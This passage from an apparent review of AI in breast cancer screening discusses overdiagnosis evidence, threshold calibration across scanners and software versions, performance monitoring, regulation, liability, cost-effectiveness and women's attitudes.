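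PRAIM found about 0.6 more cases of DCIS per 1,000 women with the software. If 20% to 72% of those cases were overdiagnosed, they would account for 0.12 to 0.43 of the one extra cancer found per 1,000 women. This assumes that the extra cases behave like other DCIS, but they may be less dangerous because they were harder to see. Some of the extra invasive cancers may also be harmless.

### Whether the extra cancers matter

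Supporters reply that software also finds more high-grade and invasive disease. This is well supported in some programmes and weakly in others. About 83% of the extra cancers were invasive in the Hungarian study of an extra reader, and 70% were in MASAI. The share was about half in Stockholm's ScreenTrustCAD, which had only 11 extra cancers, and about 40% in both Copenhagen and PRAIM.

Kelly and colleagues found that Google's software flagged 55% of higher-risk cancers, compared with 44% for the first reader. For lower-risk cancers, the gap was smaller and could be due to chance. But the higher-risk group included every invasive cancer, even the slowest-growing, so this result is weak evidence about overdiagnosis. The 84 interval cancers that the software flagged are better evidence, because they were diagnosed within about three years.

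In MASAI, 12 of the 21 extra cases of DCIS were high-grade. Hernström and colleagues consider high-grade DCIS worth finding because it is more likely to become invasive. But high grade is only limited reassurance against overdiagnosis. In Poelhekken and colleagues' model, the overdiagnosed share fell only from 24% for the lowest grade to 18% for the highest.

Of the 58 extra invasive tumours of 20 mm or less, 45 measured more than 10 mm. Invasive lobular cancer, which can be hard to see on a mammogram, was the only main type with clearly fewer cases detected (31 against 40). This difference may be due to chance, because Lunit's software flagged lobular cancers almost as often as the most common type.

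The best evidence for the reply combines MASAI's screen-detected cancers with the interval cancers that Gommers and colleagues reported. Pathologists classify invasive cancers into subtypes partly by the proteins in the cancer cells, and the luminal A subtype has the best outlook.

| Invasive cancers | Found at screening | Interval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not luminal A, with software | 98 | 43 | 141 |
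| Not luminal A, double reading | 77 | 59 | 136 |
| All others, with software | 172 | 32 | 204 |
| All others, double reading | 140 | 30 | 170 |

Among the more dangerous subtypes, screening with software found 21 more cancers than screening without it, and 16 fewer appeared later (43 against 59), as expected if the software led to earlier detection. Among the other subtypes, it found 32 more, but no fewer appeared later. Some similar cancers in the control group may be found at later screens, and some may never appear. The trial team did not plan this comparison, and the difference between 43 and 59 could easily be due to chance.

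Interval cancers cannot show whether finding more DCIS benefits women, because DCIS rarely causes symptoms. The control group had only four non-invasive interval cancers and the software group had seven. MASAI's sensitivity for non-invasive cancer therefore did not improve (Allegretto gives 90.7% with the software and 91.8% without), even though screening with the software found 23 more cases. Finding those cases can help women mainly by preventing invasive cancers, and two years is too short to see much of that effect.

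If both groups now have the same kind of screening, later rounds will show whether the control group catches up with the software group's 65 extra cancers. Any excess that remains after many years would point to overdiagnosis. Tumour stage is a further check. The software group has so far had 82 invasive tumours that were more advanced or larger than 20 mm, compared with 96 in the control group, counting both screen-detected and interval cancers. This difference is encouraging but could be due to chance.

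Comparing breast cancer deaths among women screened with and without software would show whether earlier diagnosis saves lives, but it cannot measure overdiagnosis, because harmless tumours do not cause deaths. Measuring overdiagnosis requires a long-term count of all cancers in both groups. A programme that switches everyone to software at once, as Copenhagen's did, has no comparison group of its own.

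## Testing at the site, setting the threshold and monitoring

A threshold that suits one group of women and scanners can flag twice as many women, or miss many more cancers, when either changes. A programme therefore has to test the software at the sites that will use it, in six steps:

1. Run the software on past examinations from the site, using women whose outcomes the programme knows.
2. Use the results to set the threshold.
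3. Run the software silently on live examinations, so that its output cannot affect care.
4. Begin to use the output, but keep the human readings that the software will later replace.
5. Monitor the results for as long as the software stays in use.
6. Test again after every change to the classifier, the scanners or their settings.

### Choosing past examinations

An English programme has to wait three years to count its interval cancers, and by then it may have replaced its scanners. It can therefore use two sets of examinations to choose a threshold. Older examinations with known outcomes show what share of cancers score above each possible threshold. Recent ones, even without outcomes, show how many women each threshold would flag today.

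The examinations also need the right mix of women and machines. In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) deliberately used unrepresentative Swedish data to set thresholds for three classifiers, aiming to match the detection rate of double reading. They then applied those thresholds to the target population. The ranges below cover the three classifiers.

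| Threshold set on | Applied to | Cancers detected | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philips images | GE images | 13–33% fewer | 39–78% fewer |
| GE images | Philips images | 11–33% more | 63–442% more |
| Women aged 40–49 | All ages | 19–36% more | 130–232% more |
| All but the densest breasts | All densities | 6–7% more | 27–35% more |
| Healthy women from early years, cancers from late years | All years | 17–19% more | 87–130% more |

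The error in the first row is the most dangerous, because a programme might welcome the fall in false positives without noticing the missed cancers. Checking the AUC alone is not enough, because in the fourth row leaving out the densest breasts did not change the AUC significantly, but the resulting threshold raised false positives by about a third.

Few hospitals have enough cancer cases with known outcomes to do this work alone. Schurz and colleagues used VAI.B, a shared Swedish platform that holds mammograms from three regions and lets hospitals compare products and set thresholds.

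### One threshold for each type of scanner

A manufacturer's default threshold can be far from what a site needs. Ciurescu and colleagues describe a British regional programme in which the default flagged 48.3% of women. Local calibration reduced this to 13.0%.

Even a local threshold may not suit every scanner. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran iCAD's ProFound AI on 22,673 examinations from a Swiss programme with three types of scanner. They first chose one threshold for all three types, then a separate one for each.

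| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score, all examinations | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Median score, screen-detected cancers | 75 | 74 | 28 |
| Flagged at the shared threshold of 23 | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
| Sensitivity at the shared threshold | 90.5% | 90.5% | 65.7% |
| Best threshold for the scanner | 37 | 30 | 16 |
| Flagged at that threshold | 12.9% | 17.2% | 8.4% |
| Sensitivity at that threshold | 87.8% | 90.5% | 77.1% |

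Separate thresholds reduced the share of women flagged from 18.6% to 12.7% overall and slightly raised the number of cancers detected. They did not fix the software's poor performance on the Philips scanner, where double reading had a sensitivity of 94.3%. According to an iCAD executive, most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. Blum and colleagues conclude that a programme may have to stop using software on some scanners.

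The exact thresholds are uncertain, because the Philips group had only 35 cancers and the team chose and tested the thresholds on the same examinations. The team also chose them by maximising Youden's J, which worked very badly for rule-out. But the difference in median scores is based on thousands of examinations, and a programme could detect it without knowing who had cancer.

### The silent run in London

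Kelly and colleagues ran Google's software silently at 12 sites belonging to two London services for about two months in the winter of 2023–24. The analysis included 9,266 examinations, 73 of them from women with screen-detected cancer. The team had set each service's threshold using examinations from 2016.

After about two weeks, the team checked how many women the software would have recalled. They wanted its recall rate to be no more than two percentage points above the first reader's, and arbitration to stay below 2.5 times its usual level. The software's recall rate was far above the target at both services, so the team raised the thresholds.

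| Recall rate | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Software, original threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First reader, same period | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| Software, new threshold | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| First reader, same period | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The new threshold brought the first service exactly to the two-point limit. At the second service, the software still recalled more than twice as many women as the first reader did, so the threshold there would have needed another adjustment before going live.

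The software still told cancers from healthy breasts as well as before, with an AUC of 0.98 for individual breasts in both the old and the new data, but its scores had shifted relative to the threshold. Kelly and colleagues point to newer scanners, a different mix of women and human readers who now raised fewer false alarms.

Their older data already showed the scanner effect. The software recalled 6.3% of women examined on the Lorad Selenia, made by Hologic, and 10.9% of those examined on its successor, the Selenia Dimensions. The older model accounted for 77,840 of the 115,973 examinations and the newer one for only 4,692, so the overall recall rate mostly reflected a model that was being phased out.

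The wrong threshold harmed nobody because the run was silent. If the software had been in live use as a second reader at the second service, it would have flagged 70 more women per 1,000 than the first reader did, and many of those examinations would have gone to arbitration.

A silent run is much less informative about missed cancers. In *A Prospective Analysis of Screen Detected Cancers Recalled and Not Recalled*, Smith, Walker-Stabeler and colleagues (2024) ran Mia silently in South Birmingham for eight months, during which human readers recalled 416 women, 78 of whom had cancer. With 78 cancers, a measured sensitivity of 90% would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points, and it would be sensitivity only to cancers that the human readers had found.

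Adjusting a threshold by recall rate alone is risky. If the software flags more women because more of them have cancer, raising the threshold will discard correct warnings. Before changing the threshold, a programme should check the women's ages, the share attending their first screen and the scanners in use.

### When a scanner changes

Scanners process each image to suit the human eye, and classifiers usually receive this processed version. Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026), in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, collected the settings of 498 British machines from 2023 and early 2024. They found seven models, each with two to seven versions of its operating software. None was a Lorad Selenia, the model that dominated Kelly and colleagues' data from eight years earlier.

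Settings also varied between machines of the same model. Siemens scanners used from 80% to 150% of the standard X-ray dose, and the dose affects how grainy the image is. One centre's image processing differed from that of every other Siemens machine in the audit. Mackenzie and colleagues did not measure how these differences affect a classifier's scores, but plan to do so next.

In an earlier British study, by de Vries and colleagues in 2023, a classifier began recalling many more women after a software update on Hologic scanners. Mackenzie and colleagues report that it recalled about four times as many, while Ciurescu and colleagues report three times as many. The update had changed the sharpness of the images so slightly that people could hardly see the difference. A new threshold brought the recall rate back to normal.

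Sites would have had little warning from the manufacturer's notes for that version, which list a higher dose for small breasts and optional changes to the appearance of implants and the breast edge. Mackenzie and colleagues add that sites cannot always reverse an update. A site with several scanners should therefore update one first and compare its scores with those from the others for a few weeks before updating the rest.

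Scotland's GEMINI team avoided the problem by pausing all scanner changes during their study, which a permanent service cannot do. The manufacturer had recommended recalibrating the thresholds, but the team lacked the time and approvals, so they kept the ones from earlier data at the same site. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that the software flagged 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in the earlier data. That increase was small, but a programme needs a way to approve a new threshold quickly in case a later increase is larger.

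### When the classifier changes

A new version of the classifier can be better overall and still disrupt a workflow. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) scored the same 117,709 Norwegian examinations with two versions of Transpara. Version 1.7 is close to the version used in Sweden's MASAI trial, and version 2.1 became available for clinical use in December 2024.

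| | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All examinations scoring 10 | 11,963 (10.1%) | 12,605 (10.7%) |
| Screen-detected cancers scoring 10 | 642 of 737 (87.1%) | 689 of 737 (93.5%) |
| Screen-detected cancers scoring 1–7 | 32 | 10 |
| Interval cancers scoring 10 | 90 of 200 | 89 of 200 |
| Radiologists' false positives scoring 10 | 774 of 3,071 (25.2%) | 963 of 3,071 (31.4%) |

The update looks clearly better for a programme that sorts examinations by score, because it would send 47 more of these cancers to two readers and require 642 extra second readings. However, it also gives the top score to more of the healthy women whom radiologists had recalled. Radiologists who see that score may be less willing to clear such women, so recalls could rise.

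The two versions gave the top score to almost the same number of interval cancers, but the new version raised 23 to that score and lowered 24 from it. Eleven screen-detected cancers also lost their top score, including three that both radiologists had found suspicious. A site that compares only totals would miss these cases, which may reveal a type of cancer that the new version handles worse.

Keeping an old threshold after a software update can greatly reduce specificity. *Beyond overall accuracy* (2026), a paper on tuberculosis screening, describes an update to Lunit's chest X-ray software that raised the median score from 0.35 to 0.61. With the old threshold, specificity fell from 45.8% to 23.1%. The paper recommends blocking automatic updates, running each new version silently alongside the old one, recalibrating it and keeping the option to return to the old version.

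Programmes have to repeat this testing regularly. The classifier in Germany's PRAIM study changed three times in 20 months, so a programme using a similar product would have to retest about twice a year because of classifier changes alone.

### Starting with human backup

A silent run cannot test how the software's output will influence people once it goes live. PRAIM's radiologists received training on the "normal" tags and the alerts before these were switched on. The set-up phase of the UK's EDITH trial keeps both human readers as a form of backup.

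A short period of backup tests the workflow better than it tests safety. In Kelly and colleagues' simulation, replacing the second reader meant missing 40 cancers that two people had found among 115,973 women. A site that screens 20,000 women a year would see about one such cancer every seven or eight weeks, so a month without one would be little reassurance. A programme that wants evidence on missed cancers from this phase should run it at many sites and combine the results.

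### What monitoring can detect, and how fast

Suppose a site screens 20,000 women a year, or about 400 a week, and 160 of the 20,000 have cancer. The software normally flags 6.5% of all women screened and 80% of those with cancer. The table compares two cases, one in which the share of women flagged rises to 10.9%, the rate on the newer Hologic scanner, and one in which sensitivity falls from 80% to 70%.

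| Change | Period | Expected | Observed | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More women flagged, all scanners | 1 week | 26 | 44 | 3.6 |
| More women flagged on one of four scanners, counting the whole site | 4 weeks | 104 | 122 | 1.8 |
| The same, counting only that scanner | 4 weeks | 26 | 44 | 3.6 |
| Fewer cancers flagged, one site | 1 year | 128 | 112 | 1.4 |
| Fewer cancers flagged, ten sites together | 1 year | 1,280 | 1,120 | 4.5 |

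A difference of more than three standard deviations is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the rise in flagged women affects every scanner, it will exceed three standard deviations within a week. If it affects only one, the site will detect it within a month by counting each scanner separately, but would need nearly three months using only the total.

The fall in sensitivity means 16 more missed cancers a year, but a single site cannot distinguish this from normal yearly variation in detections. The number of women with cancer who attend also varies, so the standard deviation of the 128 detections is about √128, or 11. If the site knew that exactly 160 women had cancer, the standard deviation would be only 5 and the fall would be clear. However, the site would have to wait up to three years for the interval cancers to be diagnosed before it knew that number.

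The fault will not show in the recall rate either, because the software flags about 1,300 women a year at this site, and flagging 16 fewer lowers that number by about 1%.

Control charts, which factories use to spot faults in production, can shorten the wait. Kundu and colleagues tested one called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which adds up small shortfalls over time:

Sᵢ = min(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + mᵢ − μ + k)

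Here m is the latest measurement, μ is its expected value and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. S moves back towards zero when results are good and falls further if a shortfall lasts. The chart raises an alarm when S falls below −h, and Kundu and colleagues set h at four standard deviations.

In their simulation, the chart detected a fall in sensitivity quickly and with few false alarms, but they had made the task easy. Each batch of 1,000 images contained about 34 positives, whereas 1,000 screened women have only about eight cancers. The labels for the positives were available immediately, and the fall in sensitivity came from raising one group's share of the images by 30 percentage points.

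At the invented site, a chart of monthly detections, with k set to half the expected fall, would take about 15 months on average to detect that fall and would give a false alarm about every five years. A programme can therefore rely on fast alarms for changes in recall, but it needs other evidence to notice a loss of sensitivity in time.

### Other ways to notice missed cancers

The quickest way to check a new version of a classifier is to rescore a fixed set of past cancers. The images are the same, so any difference must come from the update. In the Norwegian comparison, 58 of the 737 screen-detected cancers gained the top score and 11 lost it. At the same rates, a set of 160 cancers would have about 13 gains and two losses, enough for a site to see the direction of the change in an afternoon.

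Stored images cannot show the effect of a scanner update, because they were processed before it. The GEMINI team suggests scanning realistic breast phantoms, artificial objects that imitate breast tissue. British physicists already test scanners with a phantom called TORMAM, but it does not look much like a breast and copies differ from one another. A site that stored unprocessed images could instead process them both the old and the new way and compare the scores, but few sites keep such images.

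A site can check the classifier and the scanners daily by tracking the median score and the share of examinations in each score band, separately for each scanner and software version. A drop as large as the one on the Swiss programme's Philips machine would show within days. But almost all the scores come from healthy women, so scores for cancers could fall without noticeably changing the distribution.

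Radiologists' comments can also reveal a fault early. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* (2025) reports that 33 users of a mammography classifier in Moscow sent 8,406 responses and disagreed with the classifier in 20.8% of them. A sudden rise in disagreement is a reason to investigate, though it may mean that the readers have changed.

Interval cancers remain the only direct evidence about cancers that everyone missed. A programme should look up the software's score for each one as soon as it learns of the diagnosis. If many scored just below the threshold, or were imaged on the same scanner, the programme can act before the three-year count is complete.

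Pooling data across sites makes the remaining checks faster. If ten sites had the same fault, the fall in sensitivity across their pooled data would pass three standard deviations after five to six months. But if the fault affects only one scanner model, adding data from unaffected sites hides it, so programmes should pool results by scanner model and software version as well as by region. Pooling is most important for small groups of women. Kelly and colleagues found that two months of data from two services was not enough to judge fairness, and recommend combining data over longer, overlapping periods.

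### Who does the monitoring

In PRAIM, the manufacturer, Vara, monitored the software's predictions live. Eisemann and colleagues report that Vara had set the thresholds on past German examinations to tag 60% as normal and raise alerts on 1.5%. In use, the software tagged 56.7% as normal and reached the alert threshold on 1.5%. This close match is good evidence that the thresholds suited the German sites, but it does not show that the software's accuracy held steady.

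A manufacturer can compare many sites and knows when its classifier changes, but it has a commercial interest in the result and may not learn which women are later diagnosed with cancer. The programme holds the cancer records, so it should run its own checks, whatever duties regulators place on the manufacturer. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (2025) points to US mammography law as a possible template, since it already requires continuing review of equipment, staff and image quality.

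The EDITH trial may provide a national monitoring system for Britain. Its ISRCTN entry lists a surveillance method for national rollout among the trial's aims but does not describe it. The team will record how often the software fails and examine how readers' behaviour varies with product, threshold, experience and reading time. Because the trial tests four products, it should also show which checks work across manufacturers.

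### Examinations without a score

Software leaves some examinations unscored, and a programme must never treat a missing score as a low one. The safest rule, used in MASAI and EDITH, is to have two people read any examination that the software cannot.

In GEMINI, an old coding error ended a radiographer's session after 30 minutes without activity, so the images of 4,992 women (29.1%) were not sent to the software. The software rejected 10.4% of the examinations it did receive. As a result, it scored only 63% of the women who could have taken part. The women affected by the coding error had similar recall and detection rates to the others, so the error probably did not distort the results, but in live use it would have left thousands of women without the extra check.

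A simple daily count would have exposed that fault. It should list every examination as scored, rejected with a reason or still waiting, and the three numbers should add up to the number of women screened. Sites should also check that each machine is compatible with the software before they buy. Blum and colleagues had to exclude 4,256 examinations because one Swiss site's scanner was incompatible until September 2023.

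During the silent run, London's screening records system could not accept the software's results automatically, and it required a reason for every recall, which the software did not give. Eight of the nine NHS services that Kelly and colleagues interviewed used paper to show which reading came next. Staff valued using paper as a check that each woman got the right result, so a digital replacement needs an equivalent.

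A software outage of a few hours would delay hardly anyone. In London, the software finished a typical examination 18 minutes after the mammogram, while the first human reading came two days later. If the software replaced the second reader at the invented site, a week-long outage would create 400 extra readings, or eight hours' work at the MASAI team's rate of 50 an hour. The site could do these readings only if it still had qualified people.

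### Stopping and reviewing

A programme should decide before it starts using the software which results would make it stop, and who has the authority to stop it. Otherwise, staff who have come to depend on the software may keep explaining away poor results.

At the invented site, limits set at three standard deviations would trigger a review if the software flagged more than 40 women in a week or fewer than 12. The lower limit matters because an unusually quiet week may mean the software is missing cancers, especially where a low score means one fewer human reading. London's rates varied considerably from week to week, so a site should use its silent run to see how often these limits would raise false alarms. The site should stop the software at once for some events, such as images being attached to the wrong woman or an unannounced change of version.

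If a site stops using the software, it returns to double reading while the team looks for the cause. The team can rescore a sample of recent examinations with the previous version of the software, compare scanners and check whether the mix of women has changed. A new threshold may be enough if the software still ranks cancers above healthy examinations as well as before. Kelly and colleagues expect larger changes in the images to require retraining.

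The team also has to find the women the fault may have affected, so the site should store the score, threshold, classifier version and scanner software version for every examination. If a fault lasted four weeks at a site that sorts examinations as MASAI did, about 1,470 of the 1,600 examinations would have had only one reader. A second person could read those 1,470 in about 30 hours, and the programme could then recall any woman whose cancer the first reader had missed.

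## Approval, legal responsibility and information for women

A screening programme needs three permissions before it can replace a human reading with software. A regulator must allow the company to sell the product, the authorities responsible for screening must agree to its use, and the programme's rules must permit one fewer human reader. A product can be sold for a use that a programme forbids. Vara, for example, has European certification to report clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist, but an NHS service that used software this way would break the rule that two people read every examination.

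### Permission to sell the product

In the European Union (EU), software that helps to diagnose cancer is a medical device. The manufacturer must state what the software is for, provide clinical evidence for that use and keep monitoring the product after it goes on sale. An independent organisation (a notified body) checks the evidence before the product can carry a CE mark. The mark covers only the stated use, so a manufacturer cannot sell software for rule-out if it is certified only for highlighting suspicious areas.

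The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including medical devices that a notified body must check. Manufacturers will have to use suitable training data, design the software to log its operation and help users stay aware of automation bias. The Act also requires human oversight but does not expressly require a person to read every image.

An amendment has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Manufacturers of mammography software therefore have until August 2028.

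The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates mammography software by function:

- Detection and diagnosis software marks suspicious areas and rates them. The regulation defines it as an aid that does not replace a clinician's full review.
- Triage software tells radiologists which examinations to read first. It must not mark locations or remove any examination from the reading list.

Neither category covers rule-out, so a company would need a different kind of authorisation to sell a rule-out tool. Federal mammography law is another obstacle because it requires a qualified doctor to interpret every examination. The FDA has also approved tools that only measure breast density, according to DenseBreast-info's *Mammography AI Screening Tools, Comparative Tables*, so FDA approval does not necessarily mean a product detects cancer.

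### Which programmes allow fewer readers

Kelly and colleagues point out that replacing one NHS reader with software would require new national guidelines and changes to the screening IT system. The UK National Screening Committee, which advises ministers in all four UK countries, is responsible for recommending such major changes, according to *Interim guidance on incorporating artificial intelligence into the NHS Breast Screening Programme* (2021).

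The UK National Screening Committee has not yet recommended AI for reading mammograms. According to its *Breast cancer* page, a review it commissioned called for more evidence in 2021, and the committee then helped to set up the EDITH trial. *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (张, 2026), a Xinhua report on the trial's launch, states that the NHS will change how it reads mammograms only if the evidence shows that reading with AI is as safe and effective as current practice.

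The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* suggest supporting two human readers with AI and advise against using a single reader with AI. Both recommendations, which were still in the guidelines on 10 July 2026, are conditional, and the guidelines' expert group rates the evidence for each as very low in certainty. The group decided on them in July 2023, according to the Commission's *Working groups* page, so it could not consider MASAI's full detection results or its interval cancers.

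Ten Italian medical societies take a different view in non-binding guidelines described in AuntMinnieEurope's *Italy issues guidelines on how to use breast AI*. They would let AI decide whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram, but oppose replacing the second radiologist with AI. Both approaches remove roughly half of human readings, but the first keeps two radiologists on the examinations most likely to show cancer.

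Some Scandinavian regions have acted before national programmes. Denmark's Capital Region has had only one radiologist read each low-scoring examination since 2021. In Sweden, the southern healthcare region published its own assessment of the technology, HTA syd's *Artificiell intelligens vid bröstcancerscreening med mammografi* (2024).

Norway has been testing AI in its national screening programme since November 2024. The Norwegian Directorate of Health's consultation draft of April 2026, *Utredning av aldersgrupper i Mammografiprogrammet* (Helsedirektoratet, 2026), is mainly about which ages to invite. In it, the Directorate recommends developing the use of AI further but notes that many questions about national use remain open. The Norwegian Institute of Public Health argues in its response (FHI, 2026) that any expansion of the programme should allow for AI and other new ways of working.

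Germany's screening programme uses two independent readers, and PRAIM kept both. However, a German medical guideline quoted in DocCheck's *Was ist besser als zwei Ärzte* states that AI could reduce the work of double reading with results at least as good. Outside the screening programme, doctors in QuaMaDi, a German scheme for diagnostic mammography, have been able to use AI for the second reading since July 2025, according to the health insurer AOK (2025).

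### What evidence the authorities want

The UK committee is particularly concerned about false alarms. In its position statement, *UK National Screening Committee's approach to reviewing evidence on artificial intelligence* (2022), it stresses that a programme's specificity should be at least as high with AI as it was before. The committee also warns in *Guidance on evaluating AI for use in breast screening* (2022) that the wrong AI system could increase the harms of screening.

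EDITH should provide most of what the committee needs. Its limit of 2 extra recalls per 1,000 women came from discussions between researchers and patient representatives, according to the ISRCTN registry. Researchers will also measure costs, interval cancers and results for different groups of women, and will ask women why they opt out.

The European group has already accepted AI as an addition to two readers, on very uncertain evidence, while the UK committee is waiting for its own trial. Both positions are defensible. Adding AI this way doesn't remove a human check, so the main risks are extra recalls, overdiagnosis and cost. Removing a reader could also lead to missed cancers, and measuring that effect takes years of follow-up.

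Ciurescu and colleagues conclude that the evidence needed to replace radiologists altogether does not yet exist. They call for a randomised trial in a second health system, with follow-up for interval cancers and deaths. *Challenges in Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs*, another systematic review, criticises earlier evaluations for focusing on the accuracy of AI rather than its effects on patients and health services.

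American clinics need evidence on how AI performs with a single reader. *Establishing the Evidence Needed for AI-driven Mammography Screening* (Milch and Lee, 2025) lists better cancer detection and fewer recalls among the aims of using AI. MASAI showed that one reader with AI can replace two for most examinations, but US clinics usually have only one reader already. They would learn more from a trial that compared one radiologist with and without AI, used tomosynthesis and counted interval cancers. South Korea's AI-STREAM comes closest to that comparison, but it had no separate control group.

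### Whether it saves money

*Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* (Hill and Roadevin, 2026) simulated the lifetimes of women invited to NHS screening from age 50. The model combined British data on screening, survival and costs with the accuracy of Lunit's software in the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial. It measured health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to one year in full health.

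| Who reads | Cost per woman, compared with two people | QALYs gained per woman | Breast cancer deaths per 100,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | – | – | 1,545 |
| One person and software | £31 less | 0.00019 | 1,506 |
| Two people and software | £73 more | 0.00023 | 1,491 |
| Software only | £160 less | 0.00009 | 1,535 |

The health gains are tiny, from about 50 minutes to two hours of full health per woman. Hill and Roadevin value a QALY at £20,000, so the health gain from using software alone is worth £1.80. Nearly all the advantage of that option comes from the £160 saving. The confidence interval for the health gain includes a loss of 0.00077 QALYs, worth about £15. Removing both readers would therefore still come out ahead in the model even if women's health became slightly worse.

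The saving depends on what a human reading costs. The model uses £25.11 per reading and £5.91 per examination for the software, including its licence, IT and oversight. At the MASAI team's rate of 50 examinations an hour, £25.11 per reading would come to more than £1,250 an hour. The average radiologist's salary in the model, £113,962, is roughly £70 per working hour, or £1.40 per examination at 50 an hour. Overheads, arbitration and slower reading would raise the true cost of a reading, but if it is below about £6, replacing one reader with the software would cost more than it saves on reading.

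Hill and Roadevin tested doubling the software's cost, which adds only about £6 per examination. The result would change more if human reading were much cheaper. EDITH includes a detailed study of reading costs, which should help to settle the question.

The software-only result has other weaknesses. In the model, software alone detects 1.7% more cancers at screening than two people do, but in ScreenTrustCAD it led to 2% fewer diagnoses. Radiologists in that trial also discussed every examination the software flagged, so it did not test screening without people. Every cancer in the model would cause symptoms if the woman lived long enough. The model therefore appears to leave out tumours that would never cause symptoms, which are an important part of overdiagnosis.

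The European group's preferred combination, two readers with AI support, looks like poor value in this model. It costs about £317,000 per QALY, against a limit of £20,000. A programme that follows the European advice should therefore expect to spend more in return for better detection.

### Who answers for a missed cancer

As long as people decide on recall, they and their employers remain the most likely targets of a negligence claim. The law varies between countries, but a woman usually has to show that a competent reader would have recalled her and that an earlier diagnosis would have led to a better outcome. In the NHS, claimants normally bring the claim against the hospital trust, not the individual reader.

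If the software flagged the tumour and a radiologist dismissed the flag, the stored mark is evidence that the tumour was detectable. It does not prove that the radiologist was careless, because most of the flags that panels dismissed in Warren and colleagues' study were false alarms.

Conversely, arbitrators may clear a woman when a reader suspects cancer but the software gives a low score. They would then have to explain why they rejected their colleague's concern. A low score would be a weak defence if the tumour was plainly visible, because the software is known to miss some cancers.

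The woman might also have a claim against the manufacturer. A new EU product liability directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. She would have to show that the software was defective and that the defect harmed her, but not that the company was negligent. One missed cancer would not normally be enough to show a defect, since no classifier finds every cancer. Her case would be stronger if a fault after an update had made the software miss many more cancers.

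In rule-out, no radiologist reads the images, so a legal claim would have to focus on the manufacturer or on the programme's choice of software, threshold and monitoring. The programme would need its stored scores and software version numbers to defend itself.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how potential jurors might judge such cases. American adults read about a fictional radiologist facing a lawsuit over a missed cancer. When AI had found the cancer, 79% sided against the radiologist, compared with 64% when AI had missed it too and 65% when there was no AI. In a similar case about a missed brain bleed, telling participants that half of the AI's flags were false alarms reduced the share siding against the radiologist from 73% to 49%. In the cancer case, the same information made a smaller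 difference that could be due to chance.

The participants read only a short description and did not hear expert witnesses or discuss the case as a jury would. Even so, the results suggest that fear of lawsuits could push radiologists to recall every woman the software flags. In Stockholm, doing so would have more than doubled the recall rate. Courts should therefore hear how often the software raises false alarms.

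*Patients' Perceptions and Attitudes to the Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2021 Italian survey by Pesapane and colleagues in which about 52% of women held software developers and radiologists jointly responsible for AI errors.

### What women are told and how they can refuse

The EDITH trial includes every woman who attends a participating centre unless she opts out. Her invitation letter links to an information sheet, which the University of Warwick last updated in May 2026. She can opt out by phone, by email or at her appointment, and two people will then read her images without AI. If she opts out later, the software may already have scored her images, but the team will delete her data before the analysis.

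Some women may misunderstand what they have refused. The NHS has a national opt-out for people who do not want researchers to use their health records. In EDITH, this opt-out keeps a woman's data out of the results but does not stop AI from reading her mammogram. To refuse AI reading, she has to tell the screening centre separately.

The sheet also tells women that at least two experts make the final decisions about cancer detection. But in the sorting arm, one person can return a woman with a low score to routine screening. The statement is accurate only for decisions about recall, and many women could take it to mean that two people will always check their images.

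The sheet lists extra recalls, anxiety and a very small amount of additional radiation as risks. It does not mention overdiagnosis, or the chance that one reader and the software both miss a cancer that a second reader would have seen. It gives no figures for the risks it lists, although the European Commission's guidelines strongly recommend using numbers as well as plain language to explain the benefits and harms of screening. The sheet could easily include MASAI's recall and detection rates.

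Few women have opted out so far. In London, 43 women opted out of Kelly and colleagues' silent run, which included 10,878 examinations. In MASAI, fewer than 0.2% of women opted out. These low numbers may reflect trust, but some women may not have read the information, and in London the software could not affect their care.

An opt-out would also add little work in routine use. If England replaced one reader with software and 0.4% of women refused, human readers would have to do about 8,600 extra readings a year, which would take some 170 hours. If 10% refused, the extra readings would take 4,300 hours.

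Women's rights in routine screening depend on the country. Helsedirektoratet explains that Norwegian law treats screening as health care, which gives women a right to information about the examination. From January 2027, G-BA's *Krebsfrüherkennungs-Richtlinie* (2026), the national directive on cancer screening, will give women in Germany a right to object to data processing in mammography screening. This may not entitle them to a reading without AI.

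### Whether women accept AI

Most women in these surveys accept AI if a radiologist also reads their mammogram. In Pesapane and colleagues' survey, 88% viewed AI in screening positively and 77% supported using it at least as a second reader, but 94% wanted a radiologist to always give an interpretation.

*Patient perceptions and attitudes towards the use of artificial intelligence* reports similar views among 1,534 patients at a clinic for people with breast symptoms. There, 61% agreed to a reading by a radiologist and AI, while 67% objected to AI as the only reader. Two thirds would want a radiologist to review their images even if AI were more accurate. People with symptoms may be more anxious than women attending routine screening, so their answers may not apply fully to screening.

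Preferences also vary between countries. According to *Artificial intelligence and breast cancer screening in Serbia*, Norwegian women preferred one radiologist with AI, while most of the Serbian women in the study wanted radiologists to work without it. British women supported AI most as an aid or as a replacement for one reader, and least for triage. EDITH's sorting arm may therefore need a clearer explanation than its replacement arm.

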